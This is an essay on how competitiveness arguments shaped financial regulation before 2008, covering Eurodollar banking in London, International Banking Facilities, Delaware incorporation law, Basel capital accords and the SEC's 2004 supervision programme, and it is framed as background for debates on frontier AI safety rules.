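# Competitiveness Arguments in Financial Regulation before 2008, and What They Imply for Frontier AI Safety Rules

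## How the claim that regulation drives business abroad works

A competitiveness argument is the claim that a country should drop or weaken a rule because it would otherwise lose business, or its lead, to places with looser rules. In the decades before the 2007–09 financial crisis, bankers, ministers and regulators often used this argument to oppose bank capital rules and oversight of derivatives, and to defend gentle supervision in London and New York. Opponents of safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now similarly argue that strict rules at home would hand the lead to another country.

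The claim that regulation drives business abroad is sometimes right. Whether it was right about a particular financial rule depends on what the rule covered and how easily the affected business could move.

### The financial terms

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange streams of payments. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 per cent a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the floating rate on the same amount. In a year when the floating rate is 7 per cent, the company owes $500,000 and the bank owes $700,000, so the bank pays the company the difference of $200,000. At 4 per cent, the company pays the bank $100,000. Neither side pays the other the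 $10 million. Because a swap is only a contract, a bank with offices in New York and London can sign it just as easily in either city. Before 2008 most swaps traded over the counter (OTC), meaning privately between two parties and not on an exchange.

Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. A bank with $100 of assets, funded by $4 from its owners and $96 from lenders, has leverage of 25 to 1. A profit of $1 gives the owners a 25 per cent return, which is why they like leverage. But a $4 fall in asset value wipes out their stake, and any further loss falls on the lenders, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. If the owners had put up $10, the same profit would be a return of only 10 per cent, but the bank could lose $9 and remain solvent.

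A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Regulators usually weight the assets by risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. A leverage limit caps the bank's assets relative to its owners' money without weighting them by risk. In both cases the owners give up some return in good years, and much of the benefit goes to other people.

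Supervisors also differ in how they oversee firms. Under light-touch supervision, they mainly check a firm's systems and controls and leave its business model to its managers. An offshore financial centre is a jurisdiction that mainly serves non-residents, usually with low tax or light rules. The Cayman Islands are the standard example.

### Five steps

Spelled out in full, a competitiveness argument runs like this:

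1. The rule is costly to the firms it covers.
2. Those firms can move, or a foreign rival can gain on them.
3. Enough of them will move, or the rival will gain enough, to matter.
4. The country loses more this way than the rule saves it.
5. No other response would do better than dropping or weakening the rule.

Two other responses matter most for the last step. Several countries can agree to apply a common minimum standard, so that none gains by setting weaker rules. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells into a country, wherever the seller is based, so a firm that moves abroad still has to comply if it wants to keep its old customers.

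The second step contains two claims that need different evidence and different remedies. The relocation claim is that the regulated activity itself will move abroad. In 2011, for example, HSBC, Standard Chartered and Barclays were threatening to move their headquarters out of Britain while a government commission considered splitting retail from investment banking. The rival claim is that a foreign competitor will pull ahead even if no firm moves. Michel Barnier, then the European commissioner for the internal market, made this claim the same year when he warned that European banks could become uncompetitive if they had to hold more capital than banks in America or Asia. Counting departing firms tests the relocation claim but provides almost no evidence about the rival claim. A market-access rule removes most of the incentive to move, but a foreign rival can still grow in its home market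 and in third countries.

*Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets* (Ringe, 2016) collects these episodes and explains why the first two steps come easily in finance: a bank has no factory to move, and a tighter rule immediately lowers its profit. The third step is weaker, because Ringe judges most threats to move a headquarters to be empty. HSBC, for example, had reviewed its location every few years since 1992 and had never left when he wrote. Surveys of intention are not much help either. Some 90 per cent of senior staff in British finance said they were considering or willing to move abroad, yet a year after the European Union capped bankers' bonuses, observers saw no wholesale shift of jobs out of Britain.

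Banks did move some trades abroad on paper. From 2011 Britain charged banks an annual levy on the size of their balance sheets, at a rate that rose from 0.05 per cent to 0.21 per cent by April 2015. Banks responded by booking some of their repo trades (short-term loans secured on bonds) through foreign subsidiaries instead of London. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the place, legal form or owner of an activity to escape a rule while its economic substance stays the same. The relocation claim can therefore be true of trades even when it is false of head offices. This matters for the fourth step too, because a trade on a subsidiary's books can still bankrupt the parent, so a country may lose the tax and the oversight but keep the risk.

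### A game between two centres

Ringe distinguishes arbitrage by firms from governments' responses to it. Regulators compete only when the law lets firms choose their rules, firms use that choice, and governments change their own rules in response. In a race to the bottom, the harmful form of this competition, several regulators loosen their rules in turn to attract or keep business, and all of them end up worse off.

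A small game shows how sensible regulators can end up harming themselves in this way. Two financial centres, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, counting both the business they win and their losses when firms fail.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A lax** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by staying strict and 5 by loosening. If B is lax, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by loosening. A therefore does better by loosening, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both loosen and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both stayed strict.

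A minister in A who hears that strict rules are driving business abroad is correctly informed, and if B is lax, loosening raises A's payoff from 1 to 2. The first four steps of the competitiveness argument can hold for each country separately even though all the countries lose by acting on them. The fifth step fails because an agreement to stay strict would give each country 4, provided neither cheats.

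When a centre loosens its rules, it gains 1 and the other centre loses 3. If each lax centre were charged 3 for the loss it causes, a lone lax centre would get 2, and two lax centres would get −1 each. If B is strict, A would then get 4 by being strict and 2 by being lax; if B is lax, A would get 1 by being strict and −1 by being lax. A would do better by being strict in either case, even without a treaty. Any charge above 1 would be enough, because it would exceed what a centre gains by loosening.

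Real financial centres are unequal and compete repeatedly, so one may hold off loosening its rules for fear of how the other will respond. A Bank of England model of competing regulators treats the problem more fully. But the point about who pays still applies. Ringe argues that financial stability is a global public good, which countries enjoy whether or not they help to provide it, and that when a bank fails after a lax centre has attracted its trading, the rest of the world shares the cost. He prefers to address this with credible procedures for winding up failed banks, so that markets would punish risk-taking before it threatened everyone else. This remedy would change the same number as the charge of 3.

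### When competition improves the rules

The table assumes that the rule is worth having. Suppose instead that it is needless, and that two lax centres would get 6 each rather than 2. Each centre still loosens out of self-interest, but now competition removes a needless rule that both might otherwise have kept. Ringe thinks competition between regulators has many advantages over uniform global rules, because it lets governments find out which rules work. The incentive to loosen looks the same whether the rule is useful or needless, so the two cases can be distinguished only by whether losses follow.

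American lawyers have argued for half a century about whether competition between states to attract incorporations makes corporate law worse. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it has its offices, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Many choose Delaware. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, attacked this arrangement in an article that *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein 2000) recounts. Cary counted 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange as Delaware corporations and estimated that chartering companies brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. He argued that because managers decide where to incorporate, Delaware would write law to please them at shareholders' expense, and other states would have to match it in a race to the bottom.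 He wanted federal law to set a common minimum standard of shareholder protection.

Ralph Winter replied to Cary in 1977. He agreed that states competed, but thought competition pushed them toward laws that were better for shareholders. If a state's law is bad for shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in the companies it governs. Those companies then raise money on worse terms than their competitors and earn less, and their share prices fall until someone buys them cheaply, replaces the managers and reincorporates in a state with better law. In terms of the game, the harm from a lax rule falls on the people who choose it, so managers who want to keep their jobs will pick a law that investors like.

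The evidence mostly supports Winter. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) reviews eight studies of how share prices responded when companies announced plans to reincorporate in another state. All eight found a rise, which was statistically significant in five, and the average was 1.28 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Cary's view that managers exploit shareholders. Critics answer that a package of laws can be good on balance and still contain harmful parts. Laws against hostile takeovers look like an example, since they protect managers from the threat that Winter relied on. Nevada may be another exception. It has offered managers unusually strong protection from lawsuits, and companies incorporated there have had to correct their accounts more often than similar Delaware companies.

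Even if Winter was right about company law, it would not follow that competition improves bank regulation. By Romano's own account, the costs and benefits of company law fall almost entirely on managers and shareholders. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for shares in a badly governed company. A bank's collapse can also harm taxpayers in other countries, who have no similar way to charge the bank for that risk.

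Loewenstein doubts that there was much of a race. Both Cary and Winter had quoted a New Jersey law revision committee, which warned that protecting investors, employees and the public through company law would "drive corporations out of the state to more hospitable jurisdictions". This is a pure relocation claim. Loewenstein answers that company law does not make firms move their operations, since a firm can take its charter to Delaware and leave every factory and employee in New Jersey. For states other than Delaware, the factory is worth far more than the charter.

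Delaware has since had to defend its own position. In January 2024 one of its judges cancelled a $56 billion pay award to Elon Musk after finding that Musk, with 21.9 per cent of Tesla's shares, had controlled the negotiation over it. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and a series of other companies left for Texas or Nevada. According to *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, 2026), Delaware's legislature decided in 2025 that nobody with less than about a third of a company's shares could count as controlling it, and narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Incorporation fees supply roughly 30 per cent of the state's operating budget. The law firm Foley reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026. Companies continued to leave, and Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, counted 29 announced moves to Nevada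 and Texas by the middle of that year, against 36 in the whole of 2025. Yet about 67 per cent of the Fortune 500 were still Delaware companies when Hoggatt and colleagues wrote. Delaware changed its law after losing only a small share of its business, as one would expect if legislators respond to the threat of exit as well as to exit itself. They may instead have come to think that their judges had gone too far.

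### Attributing a decision to the argument

That ambiguity runs through the whole history of financial deregulation. A government may loosen a rule because firms threaten to leave or because its members think the rule useless. A bad outcome doesn't show which reason applied, and the losses might have come even with the rule in place. Loewenstein sat on the bar committee that recommended a new company code to Colorado's legislature in 1993. Legislators heard broad competitive arguments for it, but many of the committee's lawyers just wanted a modern code, and he saw no sign that Colorado businesses were incorporating elsewhere because of the old one. The argument probably did matter in another of Romano's examples. By 1987, two years after a Delaware ruling had exposed directors to heavier liability, thirty-five states had cut directors' exposure to shareholder lawsuits. In a number of them,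 the stated reason in the legislative record was to stop local firms from reincorporating in Delaware. But liability insurance for directors had also become scarce and expensive, which pushed states the same way. Attributing a decision to the competitiveness argument requires at least a record of the people who decided giving it as their reason at the time, and preferably some sign that they would otherwise have kept the rule.

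## Dollar banking moves to London, 1957–1981

A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit at a bank anywhere outside the United States, including places outside Europe such as Nassau or Singapore. From the late 1950s, banks in London built a huge business borrowing and lending these dollars, and American rules were a large part of the reason. This is the clearest case of business moving among all the financial cases before 2008.

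Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, used archives to trace the market's start to mid-1955, when Midland Bank, one of the big British high-street banks, began collecting dollar deposits. Historians had long dated it to 1957. Midland was having trouble attracting deposits in Britain. The Bank of England had raised interest rates to fight inflation, savers were moving their money into Treasury bills, and a cartel agreement kept the big banks from bidding against one another for deposits. Popula, an online magazine that retells Schenk's research, reports that the Bank of England was charging banks 4½ per cent for funds, while Midland could borrow dollars for 30 days at 1⅞ per cent. Midland could borrow at that rate because American rules kept the interest on a similar deposit in New York even lower.

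### The rules that made London cheaper

The main such rule was Regulation Q, the Federal Reserve's cap on the interest that banks in the United States could pay on deposits. When market rates rose above the cap, a New York bank could not legally match a London bank's offer, and it lost the deposit. It could then borrow the same money back from London, a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. American banks' borrowing in the Eurodollar market had reached $14.6 billion by the end of July 1969, according to Federal Reserve figures in *Eurodollars A Working Survey*. According to *Financial globalization as positive integration* (Braun, Krampf and Murau, 2020), round trips that began and ended in the United States came to dominate the market in the 1960s.

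The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on interest rates for large deposits of a month or more between 1970 and 1973, but banking in London still cost less. A bank in the United States had to keep a fraction of its deposits as reserves, which earned no interest, and it paid a premium to the federal deposit insurer. Chrystal (1984), in *International Banking Facilities*, explains that both charges widen the gap between what a bank pays its depositors and what it charges its borrowers. An offshore bank avoids both charges, so it can operate on a smaller margin.

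Suppose a company deposits $10 million for a year at 10 per cent, the reserve requirement is 5 per cent, and insurance costs $8,000. In New York the bank must set aside $500,000 that earns nothing, but it still owes the company $50,000 of interest on that money. With the insurance premium, the deposit costs $58,000 more in New York than in London. The New York office can lend only $9.5 million, so it has to charge about 10.6 per cent to break even. The London office breaks even at 10 per cent, so it could pay the company 10.25 per cent and still undercut New York on the loan. At an interest rate of 3 per cent the idle reserves would cost only $15,000, so the advantage of being offshore grew as interest rates rose in the 1970s.

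The US government also pushed the lending side of the business abroad, because it wanted to stop dollars flowing out of the country. From 1963 the interest equalization tax charged Americans who bought foreign stocks and bonds, which added roughly one percentage point a year to a foreigner's cost of borrowing in New York. This gave foreigners a good reason to borrow dollars in London instead. A second programme set ceilings on what banking offices in the United States could lend to foreigners. It exempted the same banks' offshore branches because, as Key (1982) explains in *Activities of International Banking Facilities*, the branches' debts did not count in the measure of the balance-of-payments deficit that the government was trying to improve. A bank could therefore make a loan from London that would have broken the ceiling in New York. Both measures lasted until January 1974.

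### Why the Bank of England allowed it

If a London bank took dollars from an Italian exporter and lent them to a Japanese importer, no sterling changed hands. The Bank of England could therefore welcome this business while keeping tight controls on the pound, and it did. Walter Wriston, the former head of Citibank, recalls in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the Bank left the Eurodollar market alone even when it put controls on sterling. Schenk considers the regulatory environment London's main competitive advantage. Burn's *The State, the City and the Euromarkets* (2006) examines how the market came to stand outside the regulated international system. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* quotes Burn attributing the market's creation to British financial elites who wanted an order "largely independent of the state".

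Foreign-currency banking grew very fast. According to the Bank of England's *The euro currency business of bank in London*, the number of institutions doing foreign-currency business in Britain rose from 132 at the end of 1963 to 193 at the end of 1969. Their foreign-currency liabilities, excluding loans between banks in London, rose from about £1.3 billion to £12.5 billion. Braun and colleagues put the net size of the worldwide market at $60 billion in 1970 and $400 billion in 1977.

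Other central banks worried that this offshore money would feed inflation and weaken their control over credit. In 1971 the central banks of the Group of Ten, the main industrial countries, set up a committee on the market at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Braun and colleagues traced its work through the archives. In reply to the committee's questionnaire of January 1972, eight central banks said that the market made inflation worse, while Britain's and Canada's disagreed. The German central bank then proposed that all the major countries restrict the market together, and Italy's proposed reserve requirements around a regulated European area. An internal Bank of England memo conceded that this was "an entirely coherent framework". But in February 1973 the committee dropped the plans, and the Bank of England asked it to stop working on regulation altogether.

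The Bank of England argued in the committee that monetary control was not in danger, and nobody there managed to prove otherwise. Several central banks admitted that the market had sometimes helped them. The committee also discovered that central banks had themselves supplied about a fifth of the market's net funds by depositing their own dollars in it. The Bank's position suited Britain, which had the banks while any loss of monetary control fell mostly on others, much as in the game between two financial centres. Braun and colleagues note that the Bank's answers fitted the national interest conspicuously well. Helleiner, in *States and the Reemergence of Global Finance*, argues more generally that states permitted and encouraged the globalisation of finance, which most accounts attribute to unstoppable markets and technology.

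### Branches without bankers

American banks followed the business abroad. In 1960 only eight had foreign branches, with $3.5 billion of assets. By early 1979 more than 130 had foreign operations, with $306 billion. These figures come from *Regulate the Euromarket* (Leach 1980), an article by a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to control the market.

Many of the new branches had no bankers. The Federal Reserve's *Branches of Member Banks in Foreign Countries* (1981) listed 85 branches in the Cayman Islands and 77 in the Bahamas at the end of 1981, compared with 27 in West Germany and 14 in France. Chrystal describes the typical Caribbean shell as little more than a name plate and a telephone. D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, found that the Cayman and Nassau branches of four of the city's largest banks existed only as a set of books in Dallas.

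The relocation claim was true of where these branches' loans were booked, but of almost nothing else. The bankers who arranged a Nassau loan worked in Dallas or New York. A branch is legally part of its bank, so the profits and losses belonged to the same shareholders as before. The federal government could still tax the profits because, as Chrystal points out, American banks paid tax on their worldwide income. In London, by contrast, the institutions the Bank of England counted did business there, and the City gained a real industry. But an American bank still owned its London branch and bore the branch's losses.

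Those losses could have been large. Leach estimated that ten banks did about 70 per cent of American banks' foreign lending, with capital of only 3.6 per cent of their assets, which is leverage of nearly 28 to 1. The reserve requirement they avoided abroad would not have helped much with such losses, since reserves mainly serve monetary control and banks need capital to absorb bad loans. Leach also complained that it was unfair for big international banks to have the same access to Federal Reserve loans as small domestic ones while holding fewer reserves against their total business. He compared this to paying a lower premium for the same insurance.

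### The failures of 1974

The question of whether that insurance covered offshore business became urgent in 1974. Franklin National, a New York bank that had expanded aggressively into Eurodollars, lost its lenders' confidence that spring. The Federal Reserve lent it about $1.7 billion before regulators closed it in October.

On 26 June 1974 West Germany's supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt after heavy losses in currency trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th-largest bank, according to Bank Underground's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (2015). It closed after the German business day had ended but while New York was still open, so some banks had paid it marks and never received the dollars they were owed. Banks in several countries then held back payments to one another. According to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends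 on learning lessons from the past*, the failure stopped international dollar clearing in New York and showed how little national supervisors had coordinated.

No treaty specified who should rescue a bank that ran short of dollars in London. Most central banks could not simply lend the dollars needed, because only the Federal Reserve can create them. That September the Group of Ten governors announced that means of providing temporary liquidity to the Euromarkets were available and would be used "if and when necessary". The magazine *Euromoney* reported a much firmer secret commitment. Braun and colleagues found a copy of its editorial in the archive, followed by a note initialled "RF" that calls the magazine's reading of the agreement erroneous. Yet in 1977 senior officials at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve said the governors' statement reflected a shared understanding that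 support would come.

Braun and colleagues go further, arguing that this message of protection was necessary for the market's rapid expansion in the 1970s. That seems too strong, since London's business had already grown more than ninefold between 1963 and 1969 without any such announcement. It did have some official support in the 1960s, when central banks' agreements to lend one another currency also helped to manage Eurodollar funding, according to research cited in *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network*. In any case, by late 1974 bankers could reasonably expect help from their home country for deposits that had escaped its reserve rules.

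The supervisors themselves responded with a permanent committee. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* dates the committee's founding to the end of 1974 and its first meeting to February 1975. That year the committee issued the Concordat, which divided responsibility for supervising banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries between home and host authorities, on the principle that none should escape supervision. It did not settle who would lend in a crisis or set a minimum level of capital, which came only with the committee's later capital accords.

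### From common reserves to International Banking Facilities

By the end of the 1970s the United States could have imposed reserve requirements on its own banks' foreign branches. An American bank would then have saved nothing by booking a deposit in Nassau, so the claim about relocation would no longer have held. The claim about foreign rivals would still have held, because a German or Japanese bank in London could have offered better terms. Leach, who wanted reserve requirements on the market, accepted this point and called for comparable rules in all the main banking countries. Federal Reserve staff studied reserve requirements for Eurobanking in 1979 and 1980, partly in connection with discussions at the Bank for International Settlements, but the central banks never agreed on a common requirement.

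American bankers had meanwhile been promoting the opposite solution, which was to allow them offshore terms at home for business with foreigners. Key traces the idea to a New York bank that approached the Federal Reserve in 1977. The city's large banks followed with a formal proposal in July 1978. New York State had already passed a tax break, conditional on the Federal Reserve's consent, after bankers promised legislators jobs and a stronger financial centre. The Federal Reserve hesitated because it worried about monetary policy and about fairness between groups of American banks. In December 1980 it invited comments on a draft, published in the New York Fed's *International Banking Facilities* (1980), and it adopted the rules in June 1981.

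International Banking Facilities opened on 3 December 1981. A facility was a separate set of accounts inside an existing bank, free of reserve requirements, interest ceilings and deposit insurance premiums. It could deal only with foreigners, other such facilities and its own parent. Non-bank customers had to leave their money for at least two business days and deposit or withdraw at least $100,000 at a time, and they could use loans only for operations outside the United States. The Federal Reserve meant these limits to keep unreserved money out of the domestic banking system. For the same reason, money that a facility lent to its parent carried the reserve requirement that already applied to loans from a foreign branch. This works rather like a market-access rule, because the requirement applies to dollars that return to the domestic system, wherever the bank first booked them.

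One can fairly attribute this decision to the competitiveness argument. The regulator had resisted for about three years, and *International Banking Facilities* (Key and Terrell, 1988) describes the purpose as letting offices in the United States do business with foreigners without the rules that burdened those offices.

### What came back

By 7 July 1982 the facilities had $118 billion in loans to, and deposits with, parties other than their own banks. By October 1983 their liabilities came to about 8½ per cent of the gross Eurocurrency market. Nearly all this business had come from elsewhere, and Chrystal reports that a statistical test by Terrell and Mills firmly rejected the idea that the facilities had increased international banking overall.

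About $34 billion of the facilities' early claims came from other books of banking offices in the United States. American branches of foreign banks accounted for 85 per cent of that, especially branches of Japanese and Italian banks, which mostly had no Caribbean shells. The rest of the early claims came largely from the Caribbean. Between the end of November 1981 and the end of January 1982, claims on unrelated foreigners fell by about $23 billion at the Caribbean branches of American banks with facilities, and by about $8 billion at their London branches. Key cautions that nobody can know what the branches would have done without the facilities, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely.

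Chrystal concludes that the Caribbean business had existed almost entirely to get round American monetary regulation. The business that stayed in the Caribbean supports this conclusion. The new facilities could not serve American residents, whose share of the Caribbean branches' liabilities rose from less than half in mid-1981 to about 70 per cent by the end of 1982. The larger London market stayed abroad even after the United States had removed most of the cost difference for foreign customers, though some of the remaining limits on the facilities may have kept it there. In July 1982 the facilities of large American-owned banks owed only $7.5 billion to unrelated foreign banks, while American banks' foreign branches had owed such banks $112 billion that April.

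Chrystal expected the facilities to create few of the promised jobs, with each employing a handful of people at most and many needing no extra staff. States still competed for the facilities. Florida exempted them entirely from local taxes and attracted 16 per cent of them. But among facilities large enough to report monthly, Florida's held only 2 per cent of liabilities, while New York's held 77 per cent. American banks also gained only modestly, because they were often moving loans from their own Cayman books to their New York books rather than winning new business. Chrystal thought medium-sized banks might benefit most, since they had some foreign customers but had been too small to open a branch offshore.

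Loosening the rules does not seem to have done much harm either. In 1988 Key and Terrell reported that the facilities had caused no problems for monetary policy or bank supervision, and described them as one more place to book transactions. The United States had copied the idea from the Caribbean, and other countries could copy it just as easily. Japan opened an offshore market in December 1986, and *International Banking Facilities Revisited* (1989) warned that new markets like this could slow the growth of the American facilities.

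## Bank capital rules from Basel I to the SEC's 2004 programme

The central banks never agreed on reserve requirements for offshore dollars, but in July 1988 they did agree on a common minimum for bank capital. American banks had helped bring this about by complaining about thinly capitalised Japanese rivals. Their competitiveness argument led to an international standard rather than looser rules at home. Over the following years, banks learned to meet the standard with less and less capital, and regulators then let the largest banks calculate their own requirements.

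### Congress, the debt crisis and Japanese banks

In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other developing countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent developing countries more than twice the banks' own capital. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, many members saw this as a rescue for the banks and wanted something in return. They got the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. According to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, the act obliged regulators to impose capital requirements. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to press other countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

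That second instruction mattered a great deal to the banks, which argued that if they alone had to hold more capital, Japanese banks would take their customers. Suppose lenders charge a bank 8 per cent and its shareholders expect 15 per cent. With capital of 6 per cent of assets, the bank pays 8.42 per cent a year to fund a loan. With capital of 3 per cent, it pays 8.21 per cent. Margins on loans to multinational companies were thin enough for that difference of 0.21 percentage points to decide who won the business.

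The example slightly overstates the advantage. A thinly capitalised bank is riskier, so its lenders and shareholders should demand higher returns, which would reduce the advantage. They have less reason to do so if they expect the government to rescue the bank, as most people expected the Japanese government to do. Either way, the complaint was about losing business to foreign rivals, rather than about banks such as Citibank moving to Tokyo.

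The Basel Committee had revised its Concordat in May 1983, as the BIS recounts, but it still had no capital standard. The Federal Reserve therefore began with a single partner, the Bank of England. On 8 January 1987 the Bank and the American regulators published a joint proposal for measuring capital. Together they supervised New York and London, where any large international bank needed an office. Both countries might extend the rule to foreign banks on their territory, so a Japanese bank could not ignore it as it could an American rule for American banks.

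In effect, the two countries were threatening to make their standard a condition of access to their markets. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, conclude that the other governments gave in only when Washington used the power of American financial markets to rule out the status quo. The Basel Committee circulated a draft in December 1987. In July 1988 the Group of Ten governors approved the final version, now known as Basel I, and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

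### The 8 per cent rule

From 1985, American regulators required banks to hold capital of at least 5.5 per cent of total assets, whatever the assets were. A bank needed as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a loan to a struggling oil driller, so it had a reason to sell the bond and keep the loan. Basel I dealt with this by giving each type of asset a risk weight and requiring capital of 8 per cent of the weighted total.

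| Asset | Amount ($bn) | Risk weight | Weighted amount ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to rich-country banks | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Business loans | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **49** |

The bank needed capital of 8 per cent of $49 billion, or $3.92 billion. At least half of that, $1.96 billion, had to be "tier 1" capital, mainly shareholders' equity and retained profits. The rest could be "tier 2", a looser category that included some long-term debt ranking behind the bank's other borrowing. So a bank could meet the rule with total assets of 51 times its tier 1 capital.

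Tier 2 also included a concession to Japan. Japanese banks held large stakes in their customers, often bought decades earlier for far less, and they could count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains as capital. This made the standard much easier to meet in 1988. But the Tokyo stock market lost more than 60 per cent of its value between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and much of that capital disappeared just as the deadline arrived.

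### Shared safety or national advantage

Kapstein, a political scientist, gave the more favourable account of the accord's origins in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989). He saw regulators in much the same position as the two financial centres in the earlier game, each reluctant to be strict alone. He argued that central bankers had come to agree on what made banks unsafe and that, under American and British leadership, they agreed to be strict together.

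Oatley and Nabors reject this and argue that American politicians faced a domestic problem, because voters resented helping the banks and the banks resented stricter rules. An international standard allowed Congress to regulate the banks while making their Japanese competitors pay part of the cost. On this view, the accord was intentionally redistributive, and expected gains were not the reason the other governments signed it.

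The sequence of events supports Oatley and Nabors on how the agreement came about, because a bilateral deal between the two countries with the most important markets would be an odd way to start if everyone already wanted the same thing. But the evidence fits less well with their account of who would lose from it. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, Wagster (1996) examined bank share prices around the news of the negotiations and found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent. The figure is hard to interpret because share prices in Tokyo were soaring at the time, but it is no sign that investors expected the accord to hurt Japanese banks.

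An agreement can serve a country's commercial interest and still make banks safer. A Basel Committee working group reported in 1999 that the average capital ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten had risen from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, but it could not establish how much of the rise the accord had caused. Banks had also been finding ways to reduce their risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ratio, without taking less risk.

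### Less capital for the same risk

The easiest way for a bank to take more risk without holding more capital was to choose riskier assets within a category. A loan to a highly rated company and a loan to a nearly insolvent one both carried a weight of 100 per cent. The safe loan earned too little to justify holding capital equal to 8 per cent of its value. A bank could sell it, make the risky one instead, and report the same capital ratio as before.

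Securitisation allowed a more elaborate version. Suppose a bank had $10 billion of business loans, which required $800 million of capital, and expected to lose $50 million on them. It could transfer the loans to a separate company, which paid for them by selling bonds to investors, and promise to absorb the first $200 million of losses itself. Even if its regulator demanded capital for the whole $200 million, the requirement fell by $600 million. Yet the bank would still bear all the losses unless they exceeded $200 million, four times what it expected. This was regulatory arbitrage through a change of legal form, and it did not require moving any business across a border.

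Banks also exploited the capital rule for credit lines. An unused promise to lend for up to a year required no capital, so banks made 364-day promises and renewed them. Such credit lines later supported many of the off-balance-sheet companies that banks set up to hold mortgage securities.

All of this was openly known, and by the late 1990s many regulators thought the weights were too crude to be worth defending. The Basel Committee had already allowed banks to use their own models for trading risks in 1996. In June 2004 it published Basel II, which extended this approach to loans. Smaller banks would use weights tied partly to credit ratings. Large banks could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would lose if that happened, and a formula would turn these estimates into a capital requirement.

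The $30 billion of mortgages in the table need $1.2 billion of capital under Basel I, or 4 per cent. If the bank estimates that 1 per cent of borrowers default in an average year and that it loses 20 per cent of the loan when they do, Basel II requires 2 per cent, or $600 million. The Basel II formula for mortgages converts the average default rate into the rate for a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years, which here is about 11 per cent. It then subtracts the 1 per cent that the bank should already have allowed for and multiplies the remaining 10 per cent by the 20 per cent loss.

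If the bank revises its average default rate down to half a per cent, the bad-year rate falls to about 6.7 per cent and the requirement to roughly $375 million. A few good years in the housing market could justify the revision. The formula may be sound, but the bank supplies its inputs and profits when they are low.

### The quarrel among American regulators

The Basel Committee had intended Basel II to leave the total amount of required capital roughly unchanged. To check, American regulators asked 26 banks to calculate how much capital they would need under the new rules. Their 2005 results showed that minimum required capital would fall by 15.5 per cent in aggregate and by 26 per cent at the median bank. The banks also calculated quite different requirements for similar loans.

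The Federal Reserve still wanted to proceed. The FDIC, which would have to repay insured depositors if banks failed, objected strongly, and small American banks complained that the new rules would give their large competitors an unfair advantage. In 2007 the regulators settled on a cautious version that required only the largest and most international banks to use the models and limited how far each bank's capital requirement could fall during the first three years. The European Union had meanwhile put its own version into effect. Large American banks now argued that they were at a disadvantage because their regulators were too slow and too strict, and the consulting firm McKinsey took up the complaint.

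The American regulators also kept their leverage limit. To count as well capitalised, a bank needed tier 1 capital of at least 5 per cent of its total assets, without risk weights. For the bank in the table that means $5 billion, compared with the $1.96 billion of tier 1 capital that Basel I required. The leverage limit would have removed most of the benefit the bank could get from low estimates of mortgage defaults. Large banks understood this and lobbied against the limit.

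Germany and Switzerland had no such limit, and at the end of 2007 Deutsche Bank and UBS each reported assets of at least 50 times shareholders' equity. European accounting exaggerated these figures by counting derivatives more fully, but both banks were still more leveraged than American commercial banks. However, the limit covered only what was on the balance sheet, and Citigroup needed a government rescue in 2008 despite meeting it.

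No American commercial bank was setting its capital by the new models when the crisis began. Five investment banks were.

### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

The Federal Reserve did not supervise Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley because they were not commercial banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities for customers, but no regulator supervised each group as a whole.

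That became a problem for them in Europe. A European Union directive of December 2002 required financial groups from outside the Union to show that a home regulator supervised the entire group to an equivalent standard. A group that could not show this might face extra capital charges on its European business or have to put that business under a separate European holding company. This market-access rule gave American firms a reason to want more supervision at home.

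The SEC had no legal power to impose that supervision, so in 2004 it offered firms the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A firm that joined would open its whole group to SEC inspection, report regularly on its finances, and keep a Basel capital ratio of at least 10 per cent. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its capital using its own mathematical models. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the firms joined because of both this favourable capital treatment and the European requirement.

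The European rule succeeded in bringing group-wide supervision to firms that had never had it. But the SEC needed the firms' consent, so it had to offer them something in return, and it offered a looser capital calculation. A firm could also leave the programme whenever it liked.

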